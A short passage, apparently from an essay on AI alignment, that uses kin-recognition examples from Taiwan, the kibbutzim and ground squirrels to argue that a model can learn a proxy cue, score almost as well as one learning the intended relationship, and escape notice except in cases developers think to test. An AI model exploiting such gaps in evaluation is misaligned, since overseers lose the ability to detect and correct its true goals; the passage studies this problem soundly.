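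The developer has to notice the error first. In ordinary families, a model that tracked shared homes would give nearly the same answers as one that tracked shared genes, and earn nearly the same score. A system that behaves well may also be able to detect differences that its behaviour doesn't show, as with the ground squirrel mothers that reared other females' pups. Developers can create cases that separate the cue from the relationship, as happened by chance in Taiwan and the kibbutzim, but only for differences they think to test.
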